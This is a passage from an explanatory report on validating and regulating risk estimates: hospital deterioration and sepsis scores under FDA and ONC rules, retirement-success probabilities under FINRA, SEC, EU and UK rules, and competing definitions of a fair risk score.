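The development cohort is the group of past patients whose data the developer used to fit the model, in this case from 200,000 admissions to four university hospitals between 2018 and 2021. The buyer needs to know whether those patients resemble its own and how the developer defined the outcome. A hospital with few intensive care beds will record fewer "deteriorations" than one with many, even if its patients are just as ill.

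In internal validation, the developer tests the model on patients from the same source as those used to build it. In cross-validation, a common method, the developer splits the data into, say, five parts, fits the model on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set.

A second test on patients set aside until the end can change which model looks best. Aslam, Chapman and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Clinical Data Infrastructure and Comparative ML Evaluation for Hospitalisation Risk Prediction*, used British general practice records to predict emergency hospital admissions among elderly patients over twelve months. In cross-validation on 570,125 patients, a neural network that uses the order and timing of medical events had a slightly higher AUC than a form of logistic regression (0.712 against 0.705). On the patients set aside, the regression had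 the higher AUC (0.733 against 0.702). The calibration slopes differed far more, at 0.817 for the regression and 0.391 for the network, even after recalibration. Aslam and colleagues consider the regression suitable for direct clinical use, which seems premature because its estimates were still somewhat too extreme and the test patients came from the same database.

External validation uses patients from other places, and ideally other researchers carry it out. Bakumenko and colleagues suggest that developers partly anticipate it by training on older data and testing on recent data, or by training at one hospital and testing at another. They also want developers to test the model with inputs missing and to decide in advance how the software should handle those cases. This matters for the deterioration score because a missing blood test may mean that the laboratory was slow or that the doctor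 saw no reason to order one, and in the second case the patient is probably healthier.

The hospital then runs the score on its own admissions from the past year. The estimates average 10%, but only 5% of the patients deteriorated, so the hospital recalibrates the score with the equation given earlier.

The next step is a silent trial, in which the software runs on live data for a few months but staff do not see the estimates. This reveals problems that a test on old records can miss. For example, a record may show a blood test at 6 a.m., when the nurse took the sample, although the result arrived at 9. A test on old records could then use a result that would not yet have been available in live use. Otles and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, followed a score for a hospital-acquired infection at the University of Michigan. Its AUC was 0.778 on the previous year's records and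 0.767 in live use. They traced most of this small loss to differences in how the systems for past and live records supplied the data.

### Net benefit and decision curves

AUC and calibration do not show whether the hospital would do better with the score than by reviewing every patient or none. Vickers and Elkin proposed a measure for this in 2006, called net benefit:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t / (1 − t)

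TP is the number of flagged patients who deteriorate, FP is the number of flagged patients who do not, n is the total number of patients, and t is the threshold. The last factor converts false alarms into the same unit as correct alarms. At a threshold of 10% it is 1/9, so nine false alarms offset one correct alarm, as in the ovarian tumor example.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients deteriorate. Before recalibration, the score flags 300 patients, 40 of whom deteriorate, so its net benefit is 0.040 − 0.260/9, or about 0.011. After recalibration, the AUC is the same, but the score flags 120 patients, 30 of whom deteriorate, and the net benefit rises to 0.030 − 0.090/9, or 0.020. This is the same net benefit as finding 20 deteriorating patients per 1,000 with no false alarms.

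The recalibrated score misses ten more deteriorating patients but saves 170 unnecessary reviews, which at nine to one count for about 19 patients. Doctors who find that trade unacceptable do not really have a threshold of 10%. They should choose a lower one, and a decision curve shows what happens if they do. It plots net benefit against the threshold. Here are four points from the curve for the recalibrated score, with net benefit per 1,000 patients:

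| Threshold | Patients flagged | Of whom deteriorate | Net benefit of the score | Net benefit of reviewing everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 450 | 46 | 38 | 31 |
| 5% | 300 | 40 | 26 | 0 |
| 10% | 120 | 30 | 20 | −56 |
| 20% | 50 | 18 | 10 | −188 |

Reviewing no one always has a net benefit of zero. At a threshold of 2%, the score is only a little better than reviewing everyone, so a hospital this worried about missed cases might reasonably hire more nurses and review everyone. At 10%, reviewing everyone does more harm than good by the hospital's own weights, and the score is clearly useful.

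The calculation leaves out the price of the software. It also assumes that a review helps the patient.

### Impact studies and monitoring

An impact study tests that last assumption by comparing how patients fare when staff see the score and when they do not. The most convincing studies randomly assign wards or hospitals to use the score or not, but many compare outcomes before and after a hospital introduces it, or as a group of hospitals introduces it one by one.

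*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar and colleagues, 2020) describes the staged introduction of a deterioration score at Kaiser Permanente hospitals in Northern California. Among patients whose estimates reached the alert level, the risk of death within 30 days was about 16% lower where the program was running than where it had not yet started. Specially trained nurses read the alerts remotely and called the ward when a patient needed attention. The study therefore measured the combined effect of the score, the nurses and the ward's response, and a hospital that buys only the software should not expect the same result.

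Once staff act on a score, it becomes harder to check. Suppose 14% of a certain group of patients would deteriorate without a visit from a nurse, and the score correctly gives them 14%. Nurses visit them and prevent about a third of the deteriorations, so only 9% deteriorate. An analyst who compares the scores with outcomes concludes that the score is too high and recalibrates it to 9%. Later patients in this group then fall below the threshold for a visit, and 14% of them deteriorate. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh described this problem in their 2019 paper, *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*.

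The hospital can at least record which patients the nurses visited and what the nurses did, and separately analyze the patients who received no extra care. That comparison is imperfect, because nurses probably skip the patients who look well. Withholding alerts for a small random group would give a more reliable comparison, but a hospital that already believes the alerts save lives will find that hard to justify.

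### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that requires prompt treatment. Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital records software, offered a model that estimated each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals used it. Epic had developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The company reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but outsiders could not examine the model, and there was little independent evidence of its accuracy.

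In 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They looked back at 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. They used the scores the model had produced before sepsis began, or throughout the stay if the patient never developed it.

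| | Result at Michigan Medicine |
|---|---|
| AUC | 0.63 (Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83) |
| Hospitalizations with an alert | 6,971 (18%) |
| Sepsis cases with an alert | 843 (33%) |
| Sepsis cases without an alert | 1,709 (67%) |
| Share of alerts followed by sepsis | 12% |

The alert figures are for a score of 6 or more, within Epic's recommended range. Staff would have needed to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. If nine unnecessary reviews are acceptable for each necessary one, the alerts had a net benefit of only about 4 true positives per 1,000 hospitalizations. They also added little to what doctors already knew, as only 183 of the 843 patients had not received antibiotics promptly. The score was also poorly calibrated.

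Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. A different alert threshold would have changed the number of alerts and missed cases, but not the AUC.

Part of the gap probably came from the definition of sepsis, since the researchers used clinical criteria and Epic had relied more on billing records. Measured accuracy also depends heavily on when the predictions were made. Kamran and colleagues (2024) tested the model again on about 77,000 Michigan hospitalizations in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. The AUC was 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole stay, 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and about chance when they counted only those made before the first signs that doctors had begun treatment. A model that counts an order for antibiotics as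 a sign of risk will look accurate, but its score adds little for the doctor who placed the order, who already suspects an infection.

In October 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model. The company adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis, made the model less dependent on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. The 2021 figures therefore apply only to the old version. A hospital considering the new version would need a new external validation and its own silent trial.

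### When US law treats a score as a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision support software from the definition of a device. As the FDA (2026) explains, software must meet four criteria to qualify:

1. It does not analyze medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart trace.
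2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses and test results, or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional. Software that advises patients does not qualify.
4. It lets the professional review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The third criterion has caused the most trouble for risk scores, because it is unclear whether "12%" is a recommendation. The FDA's 2019 draft guidance left room for risk scores to escape regulation in some circumstances, according to Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* (2022). But under the final version, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), software failed the third criterion if it "identifies a risk probability or risk score for a specific disease or condition". Almost every score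 in this field does that, so almost every one counted as a device. By then, the Epic sepsis model had been in use for years without FDA authorization.

In January 2026 the FDA deleted that sentence. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency did not replace it with a statement that risk scores meet the criterion. Software that gives a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive" still fails the criterion. But if "only one option is clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA will use enforcement discretion, meaning it does not intend to enforce the device rules. That wording suits a recommended drug better than a probability, so developers of risk scores have to rely mainly on the agency's examples, such as software that "predicts risk of future cardiovascular events" from weight,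 smoking, blood pressure and a blood test.

| What the software estimates | FDA position since January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Future cardiovascular events, from the inputs above | Enforcement discretion |
| A cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours | Regulated as a device |
| Future cardiovascular events, also using genetic data of unproven relevance | Regulated as a device |
| Death or complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Enforcement discretion |
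| Death during surgery or the hospital stay, from near real-time measurements, to guide urgent care | Regulated as a device |
| Hospitalization for heart failure, from daily heart rate and similar readings | Regulated as a device |
| Sepsis or stroke, with an alert to staff | Regulated as a device |

The hypothetical deterioration score almost certainly remains a regulated device, because nurses have to act on it within hours. If it used hourly heart rates, it would also fail the first criterion, since the FDA treats repeated measurements as a pattern. The status of a score that predicts readmission within 30 days is less certain because, as Gonzalez and Newberger note, the FDA does not say at what point between 24 hours and the longer periods its discretion begins.

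Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental deregulatory shift, because the agency kept many of its policies. Gonzalez and Newberger say the agency now reads the exemption more broadly, note that it did so without public comment, and ask whether it has put innovation ahead of patient safety. Covington is right about sepsis alerts. For long-range risk scores, the change is large in practice, because developers can now sell some of them without FDA review. Those developers' position is not very secure, though, since the scores are still legally devices, the guidance is not binding, and the FDA can withdraw its enforcement discretion.

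A hospital should ask every supplier whether the FDA has authorized the score, or whether the supplier considers the score excluded from the device definition or relies on the FDA's enforcement discretion. The agency has reviewed the product only in the first case. For example, the FDA authorized Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore in April 2024 to help diagnose sepsis and predict it within 24 hours.

The fourth criterion is still useful to the buyer in the other two cases. The FDA recommends meeting it with a plain-language description of the method, development data and validation results, so that doctors can judge whether the score suits their patients. In one FDA example, software trained on 100,000 mammography cases from ten sites is a device partly because the supplier does not explain whether the development and validation data were independent. The supplier of a general language model could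 not easily provide such a description for one disease.

### Source attributes and HTI-5

Many hospitals get their risk scores through their records software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies such software. Certification is voluntary, but National Law Review reports that more than 96% of hospitals use certified products.

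Since January 2025, certified software that supplies a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about the tool, which ONC calls source attributes. They cover who developed and funded the tool, its intended patients and known risks, its training data, its validation and performance, and how the developer maintains it. According to ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), the entry on external validation includes where the outside data came from, who ran the test, how representative the patients were, and how the test worked. A buyer could have learned from such an entry that only the developer had tested a sepsis model. Developers of certified software also had to manage the risks of their predictive tools.

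ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), removes both the source attributes and the duty to keep them up to date. The proposal, known as HTI-5, would have dropped 34 of the 60 certification criteria and removed the source attributes from another, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. The final rule drops only 14 criteria, revises seven and keeps 39, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026). The rule was published on October 28, 2026, and GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* gives December 28 as its main effective date. The old requirements apply until then, so hospitals still have a few weeks to save the information about the tools they use.

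Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarizes ONC's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the information during care, compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. Most public comments on this part of the proposal opposed it. Some pointed out that the main readers of the information were the people who choose and oversee a hospital's software, not doctors treating patients.

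That objection is convincing. A lender's staff do not read the validation report before each loan either, but the bank could not approve the model without it. But Nonalgorithmic goes too far in concluding that the discrimination rule is now the only minimum federal requirement for many tools outside FDA review. A tool that falls outside the device definition under the 2016 exclusion still has to meet the fourth criterion, and so does one that benefits from enforcement discretion. Suppliers of certified software, however, no longer all have to fill in a standard list that buyers can compare.

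A hospital can put the same list into its purchase contract and require an update with every new version. It also has to organize its own monitoring, including recording how often staff overrule a tool. Nonalgorithmic gives an example from a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas the software approved 62% of requests, and clinicians' review of the rest raised the total to 84%. Clinicians therefore reversed more than half of the software's non-approvals, which is known only because the program kept records of both steps.

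### How a purchaser can use the research standards

Suppliers often answer questions about validation with a published paper. Three documents help a hospital to judge it.

TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a checklist of 27 items that authors should report about a prediction model, whether they used regression or machine learning. The items cover the source and dates of the data, the definition of the outcome, the number of patients, the handling of missing values, and performance, including calibration and results for subgroups. A purchaser can check a paper against the list and send the supplier a list of what is missing. If the paper on the deterioration score gives an AUC of 0.82 but no calibration plot, the hospital can start by asking for the plot. A complete report does not guarantee a good model, since authors can fully describe a badly designed study.

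Reviewers can use PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, to assess the design. They answer 16 questions about how the developers built the model and 18 about how they or others tested it, grouped under patients and data, predictors, outcome, and analysis. They then judge whether the results are likely to be biased and whether they apply to the intended use. A reviewer who asked whether every predictor would be available and still useful at the time of prediction would have questioned the use of antibiotic orders in the first Epic model. Answering the questions requires a statistician as well as a clinician, and a small hospital may have to share a statistician with neighboring hospitals.

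TRIPOD-LLM, also from 2025, adapts the reporting checklist to language models. It has 19 main items, and authors choose those that fit their task. They should report the exact model and version, how recent its training data are, the prompts and the settings. A hospital that uses a different prompt or version cannot rely on the published calibration.

None of the three binds a hospital or a supplier, and neither does the guidance that the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, issued with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. Its seven elements are governance, patient privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. Under the guidance, hospitals should ask during procurement how the supplier tested the tool, whether the supplier looked for bias, and whether anyone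 can validate or tune the tool on patients like the hospital's own. After that, they should monitor it in proportion to the risk, so a deterioration score would need closer attention than software that schedules appointments.

The guidance sets no minimum for calibration or net benefit. It could still influence hospitals considerably, because they depend on accreditation and tend to follow the accreditor's advice before it becomes compulsory. The two organizations also planned more detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification.

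### Britain

In Britain, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating disease. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) generally treats software that calculates a patient's risk to guide their care as a medical device. Britain has no broad exemption like the American one for tools whose reasoning a doctor can review. Under the 2002 regulations, much of this software falls into the lowest risk class, where the maker itself declares that the product complies. The MHRA has long planned to move more of it into higher classes. In the EU, most software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment already needs assessment by an outside body.

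The MHRA said in 2023 that a general language model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims for it. If a company adapts the same model to estimate the risk of sepsis and sells it for that purpose, it probably is a device. A doctor who asks a chatbot for the risk is using something that no device regulator has examined.

British hospitals and general practices also have guidance from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), a public body that writes guidelines for the health service in England. NICE names particular scores and often gives the threshold. American hospitals and practices mostly lack such a body.

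| Score | What it estimates | NICE's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| QRISK3 | Cardiovascular disease within ten years | Offer a statin at 10% or more |
| Kidney Failure Risk Equation | Need for dialysis or a transplant within five years | Refer to a specialist above 5% |
| GRACE | Death within six months of certain heart attacks | Consider early angiography (imaging of the heart's arteries) above 3% |
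| NEWS2 | Severity of illness in suspected sepsis, in points | Treat as high risk at 7 or more |

The first three are probability estimates. NEWS2 is only a risk score, which adds up points for breathing, blood pressure and other signs. It has the advantage that a nurse can calculate it by hand and see why it is high. NICE also leaves room for judgment, and tells doctors not to rule out a statin just because QRISK3 gives less than 10%. (QRISK3 takes ethnicity into account, which raises a question of fairness as well as accuracy.)

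NICE recommends an equation, but GP practices buy the software that runs it. In 2016 the MHRA warned that a widely used records system had been calculating QRISK2, the predecessor of QRISK3, incorrectly for some patients. The software had misread some of the codes in patients' records, although the equation was sound. GPs had to recheck patients who might have been taking statins unnecessarily or going without statins they needed.

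The health service in England has two safety standards for clinical software, one for the manufacturer and one for the organization that installs it. Both organizations must keep a hazard log and have a qualified clinician sign off on the safety case. If the score comes from a published equation, a hospital can also test the software by entering a few dozen invented patients whose correct scores it has calculated separately, and repeat the test after every update.

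## What does investment advice require of a stated likelihood?

Securities regulators' rules on stated likelihoods mostly concern who may receive the number, what explanation comes with it, and whether the advice suits the client. Few rules address whether the number is right, partly because that can take so long to check. A hospital can check a 48-hour deterioration score within days, and a lender can check a default probability after a year, but an adviser who tells a 45-year-old that a retirement plan has a 70% chance of success has to wait twenty years.

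### How a tool arrives at a chance of success

Suppose the client has $300,000 in a retirement account, will add nothing to it, and needs $600,000 in today's money at 65. The adviser assumes the account typically grows by 5% a year after inflation, with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. A Monte Carlo tool draws a random return for each of the twenty years. In one run, the account might gain 9% in the first year, reaching $327,000, then lose 14% in the second, falling to about $281,000, and so on until the client is 65. The tool repeats this 10,000 times. If the account reaches $600,000 in 7,000 of the runs, the tool reports a 70% chance of success.

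Most plans include yearly savings and withdrawals, and these generally have no exact formula, so tools simulate them. This plan is simple enough to check by hand. If the logarithm of each year's growth follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.12, and g is the typical growth rate, then

P(success) = Φ((20 × ln(1 + g) − ln 2) / (0.12 × √20))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The answer depends heavily on g:

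| Assumed growth after inflation | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 3% | 42% |
| 4% | 57% |
| 5% | 70% |
| 6% | 81% |

Running the tool again with the same assumptions would usually change the result by less than one percentage point, but lowering the assumed growth from 5% to 4% changes it by 13 points. Somnath Basu, a finance professor, warned in InvestmentNews' *Some experts question industrywide popularity of Monte Carlo simulations* that overly optimistic assumptions in retirement planning can be catastrophic.

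An adviser cannot tell from past returns which row is right. Even with a hundred years of independent returns, an estimate of the typical growth rate would have a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points either way. If the best estimate were 5%, the client's true chance could be anywhere from about 36% to 92%.

Having more clients does not help an adviser check the estimates much either. If an adviser gives 1,000 people of the same age the same plan and the same investments, they all live through the same twenty years of markets, so either all of them reach the goal or none do. A lender with 1,000 borrowers learns far more about its estimates.

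### FINRA's ban on projections and its exception for tools

In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes rules for broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers, under the oversight of the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA's Rule 2210 bars brokers from predicting or projecting investment performance in their communications, with some exceptions. According to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change* (2026), the ban protects investors who may be unable to judge the risks and limitations of a projection. One exception lets a broker's calculator show what $300,000 becomes at 5% a year, because that is arithmetic, but it does not cover a calculator that also shows how likely the 5% return is.

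*Notice to Members 02-51*, issued by FINRA's predecessor NASD, records that NASD staff read the ban as also prohibiting brokers from giving customers automated tools that show the probability of a desired result. NASD later announced that the SEC had approved an exception in September 2004 and that it took effect in February 2005.

That exception is now Rule 2214. It covers an "investment analysis tool", meaning an interactive tool that uses simulations and statistical analyses to present the likelihood of various investment outcomes. FINRA's *2214. Requirements for the Use of Investment Analysis Tools* sets out what the tool, its reports or related advertising must disclose:

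| Required disclosure | In the retirement example |
|---|---|
| The criteria and method, including limitations and key assumptions | The 5% growth, the 12-point standard deviation, and the assumption that one year's return does not affect the next |
| That results may vary with each use and over time | A second run might give 69%, and next year's assumptions might give 60% |
| Where applicable, which investments the tool considers, how it selects them, and whether and why it favors some | Whether the tool favors funds that pay the broker |
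| A warning, in FINRA's wording, that the likelihoods are hypothetical and not guarantees | The same text for every tool |

The disclosures must be clear and prominent. FINRA can demand access to a tool and require the broker to change it or stop offering it. However, Rule 2214 does not require evidence that plans given a 70% chance succeed about 70% of the time. A broker that raises its assumed growth rate from 5% to 6% can meet the disclosure rules by describing the new assumption, although FINRA's general ban on exaggerated or unwarranted forecasts still applies. The last amendment to Rule 2214 took effect in January 2018.

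### The 2026 exception for projected returns

*The SEC Just Let Brokers Put a Target Return in Writing* (Gayed, 2026) reports that the SEC approved another exception to Rule 2210 on October 15, 2026. The exception lets brokers give a projected or targeted return for a security, portfolio or strategy, such as 8% a year for a fund. They don't have to say how likely that return is, so the client may learn less than from a Rule 2214 tool.

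According to *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule* (Almazora, 2026), a broker who communicates a projection needs written procedures designed to ensure that the communication is relevant to the likely finances and goals of its intended audience. The broker must also give that audience enough information to understand the assumptions, risks and limitations, and keep records of where the projection came from. FINRA expects brokers to send projections only to investors with the expertise and resources to evaluate them, which generally rules out mass advertising. FINRA does not appear to have announced a start date for the rule by early December.

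FINRA argued that the old ban confused investors, because investment advisers could already show them projections for the same products. The ban also gave companies a reason to sell securities without a broker. The SEC notice reports that brokers took part in only 5% to 10% of private offerings each year, in a sample of about 280,000 offerings between 2013 and 2022.

The original proposal would have required brokers to have a reasonable basis for their assumptions, keep records supporting it, and disclose whether a projection was net of fees and why actual results might differ. FINRA removed these requirements in June 2026. PIABA (2026), an association of lawyers who represent investors, objected that projections are inherently misleading in most circumstances and that FINRA had removed nearly all the safeguards. It argued that stating the reasonable-basis requirement would not burden brokers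 if the general rules already impose it, and that investors need it if they don't.

When FINRA dropped the requirements, it wrote in its *Response to Comments* (2026) that it could not identify any case in which a projection without a reasonable basis would comply with its general standards. Brokers had also complained that fund companies often do not give them the data to check a projection. FINRA does not generally expect brokers to verify every assumption in someone else's projection, but they should evaluate the source and whether the available information supports the figure. The Investment Company Institute (2026), which represents fund managers, called the deleted requirements duplicative and said projections can help investors make decisions. In an earlier letter, summarized in FindKnowDo's *ICI Backs FINRA Proposal Permitting Projections in Marketing to Retail Investors*, it gave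 retirement planning as an example.

PIABA has the better argument on fees and records. In the retirement example, a 1% annual fee lowers the chance of success from 70% to 56%, and a client who sees only "70%" can't tell whether the adviser has included the fee. According to Gayed, the SEC's answer is that the general standards and the duty to record sources effectively make brokers substantiate their figures. But a broker can record that a figure came from a fund company without explaining why the company assumed 8%.

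Still, the deleted requirements would not have made projections accurate. A broker could find a reasonable basis for assuming 4%, 5% or 6% growth, and the projected chance of success would range from 57% to 81% depending on the choice. Disclosure is limited too, because few clients could tell from "we assume 5% growth" how much their 70% chance of success depends on that assumption. Showing them the chance of success at all three growth rates would help more than a longer warning.

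### What US law expects of the advice itself

The SEC's marketing rule applies to investment advisers but not to brokers. It defines "hypothetical performance" to include projected returns, targeted returns, results from model portfolios, and results from applying a strategy to past data. Advisers may advertise hypothetical performance on conditions much like those FINRA has now adopted. The rule exempts interactive tools that show the likelihood of investment outcomes, provided the adviser makes disclosures similar to those in FINRA Rule 2214. Almazora reports that in 2024 the SEC fined five advisory firms for advertising hypothetical performance without the required procedures for ensuring it was relevant to the intended audience.

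Advisers also have a fiduciary duty to act in the client's best interest. In a 2019 interpretation, the SEC said this duty includes investigating an investment well enough to avoid basing advice on materially inaccurate or incomplete information. This is probably the closest US securities law comes to requiring that a stated likelihood be accurate. An adviser who assumed 10% growth after inflation and told the client that the plan had a 99% chance of success would struggle to defend the advice, but one who assumed 6% instead of 5% probably would not.

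Brokers have a similar duty under Regulation Best Interest, but only when they recommend a transaction or strategy to a retail customer. The duty does not cover projections shown without a recommendation. NASAA, the association of state securities regulators, therefore wanted brokers to give retail investors projections only with a recommendation, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Broker/Dealer Firms Receive Green Light on Projecting Investment Performance*. It also wanted brokers' procedures to ensure that those investors could understand the projections. FINRA declined to limit projections to recommendations, saying that its content standards protect customers in either case.

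In July 2023 the SEC proposed a stricter rule on predictive data analytics. Brokers and advisers that used technology to predict or guide investors' behavior would have had to eliminate or neutralize conflicts of interest that put the firm ahead of the investor. For example, a firm might have had to fix a planning tool that assumed higher growth rates for the firm's own funds, making them look more likely to meet the client's goal. Rule 2214 only requires brokers to disclose that kind of favoritism. Industry groups objected that the definition of technology was broad enough to include a spreadsheet, and the SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

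### The European Union and Britain

EU law regulates the estimate itself somewhat more, with requirements that resemble the ones FINRA dropped. Under the rules that implement MiFID II, the main EU law on investment services, a firm that gives clients information about future performance must base it on reasonable assumptions supported by objective data. The firm must also disclose the effect of fees when it shows gross figures, cover both good and bad markets, and warn that forecasts are not reliable indicators of future performance.

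Before recommending an investment, an EU firm also has to assess whether it suits the client's knowledge, finances, ability to bear losses, goals and tolerance for risk. A plan with a 70% chance of success may suit someone who could work until 68 if it fell short, but not someone whose health makes that unlikely. Using an automated system does not reduce the firm's responsibility for this assessment.

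For packaged products, such as investment funds and insurance-based investments, the EU prescribes how to calculate the scenarios. Retail investors receive a document showing what they might get back in stressed, unfavorable, moderate and favorable conditions, but not how likely each one is. The original method typically used the previous five years of returns, so after a long rise in markets even the unfavorable scenario could look attractive. For an investment as volatile as the one in the retirement example, the standard error of a five-year average return is more than five percentage points a year. Since 2023, the scenarios for most funds have used at least ten years of past results. A compulsory method lets investors compare products, but any flaw in it affects every document.

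Britain is replacing this document with one that relies on past performance instead of prescribed scenarios. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates investment firms in Britain, has long capped the growth rates assumed in pension projections, at 2%, 5% and 8% before inflation for many products. The caps stop companies from competing to show the most optimistic forecast, but they don't ensure that 5% is the right assumption.

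Since April 2026, authorized British firms have also been able to offer "targeted support". The firm defines groups of customers with similar circumstances and prepares a suggestion for each group. It might suggest smaller withdrawals to people in their late fifties who are taking out more than 8% of their pension savings a year. The firm needs good reason to think the suggestion suits the group, but it does not assess each person's full circumstances, and it has to make that clear.

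Any likelihood the firm gives in targeted support should therefore describe the group. Even if 60% of such customers would run out of money by age 80, a customer with a large second pension would have a much lower risk. A chatbot that asked about that pension and adjusted both the estimate and the suggestion would be moving toward personal advice, which requires a different permission.

### When a chatbot gives the odds

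InvestmentNews' *Follow the rules, ask questions when using gen AI, Finra tells firms* (2024) reports that FINRA reminded firms its existing rules apply when brokers use generative AI. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, a FINRA report urges firms to supervise these tools across the whole business, reduce the risk of inaccuracy and bias, and ensure that suppliers' models also comply with the rules.

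A broker's chatbot would probably not qualify for the Rule 2214 exception if it only wrote "about 70%", because it would not have produced a simulation or statistical analysis. It might qualify if it ran a Monte Carlo simulation and disclosed its assumptions. The new exception for projected returns would not help a chatbot open to the general public, because the broker could not show that the projections were relevant to its audience.

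Supervision is also difficult. A qualified supervisor at the broker must currently approve most retail communications before use, according to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026). A standard answer counts as a retail communication if it reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days, but an answer sent to one customer does not. In July 2026 FINRA proposed changes to this system, partly because of generative AI, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The proposal would let firms match their supervision of social media to the risk.

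The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) took a similar position in a May 2024 statement. Firms remain responsible for their decisions and must act in clients' best interests whatever tools they use. The statement also covers staff who use public chatbots such as ChatGPT without their managers' knowledge.

The rules are less clear when a saver asks a general chatbot directly. In the United States, a business that advises people about securities for compensation may have to register as an investment adviser. Publishers of impersonal commentary are exempt, but that exemption would be hard to apply to an answer based on the saver's age, account balance and goals. No US court or regulator appears to have decided whether the company behind a general chatbot is an investment adviser. In the EU and Britain, regulated investment advice generally requires a personal recommendation about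 a particular investment, so telling a saver that her plan has a 70% chance of success probably does not qualify, though telling her to move her savings into a specific fund might.

Regulators have so far mostly warned consumers. In March 2025 ESMA cautioned people against relying on public AI tools for investment decisions, since the answers may be wrong or out of date and the tools are not authorized advisers. In November 2025 the FCA pointed out that Britain's financial ombudsman and compensation scheme do not cover advice from general chatbots. Language models' fairly good record at forecasting some public events is weak evidence that they can forecast the results of a twenty-year savings plan. Some suppliers' terms also restrict financial uses.

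A professional adviser who copies the chatbot's 70% into a client's plan is responsible for that figure. The adviser would need to know what growth rate the estimate is based on, but the chatbot may not have used one.

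## When is a risk score fair, and what does the law test?

Researchers use several definitions of a fair risk score, and a score that meets one of them often fails another. Three definitions come up most often in lending, insurance and medicine. Each compares groups of people, such as men and women:

- Calibration within groups means that the estimates are calibrated in each group separately, so 10% means the same for men as for women.
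- Equal error rates mean that a lender refuses the same share of reliable borrowers in each group, and approves the same share of those who go on to default.
- Equal selection rates mean that the lender approves the same share of each group.

Calibration within groups is a property of the score alone, as *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out. Error rates and selection rates also depend on the threshold, so a lender can change them without changing the model.

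### A calibrated score and two groups

Suppose the lender from the earlier examples, which refuses anyone scored above 10%, buys a score that takes only two values, 5% and 30%. The lender receives 1,000 applications from group A, where 10% of applicants would default, and 1,000 from group B, where 20% would.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants given 5%, whom the lender approves | 800 | 400 |
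| Of these, applicants who default | 40 | 20 |
| Applicants given 30%, whom the lender refuses | 200 | 600 |
| Of these, applicants who would have defaulted | 60 | 180 |
| Share of all applicants refused | 20% | 60% |
| Share refused among those who would have repaid | 140 of 900 (15.6%) | 420 of 800 (52.5%) |
| Share approved among those who default | 40 of 100 (40%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |

The score is perfectly calibrated in both groups. The lender treats everyone with the same score alike, and it earns an average of $50 per approved loan in both groups. But it refuses more than half of the reliable borrowers in group B and fewer than one in six of those in group A.

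The lender could equalize the approval rates by also accepting 400 of the 600 people in group B who have a score of 30%. It would lose an average of $200 on each of those loans, or $80,000 in total, which is more than the $60,000 it earns on all the others. About 120 of the 400 would default and damage their credit records. The lender would also be applying a different threshold to each group, which US law generally treats as intentional discrimination if the groups differ by race or sex.

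### Why the definitions conflict

A dispute over criminal justice software made this conflict widely known. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. It found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants had received high-risk scores nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the developer, replied that defendants with high-risk scores reoffended at about the same rate in both groups.

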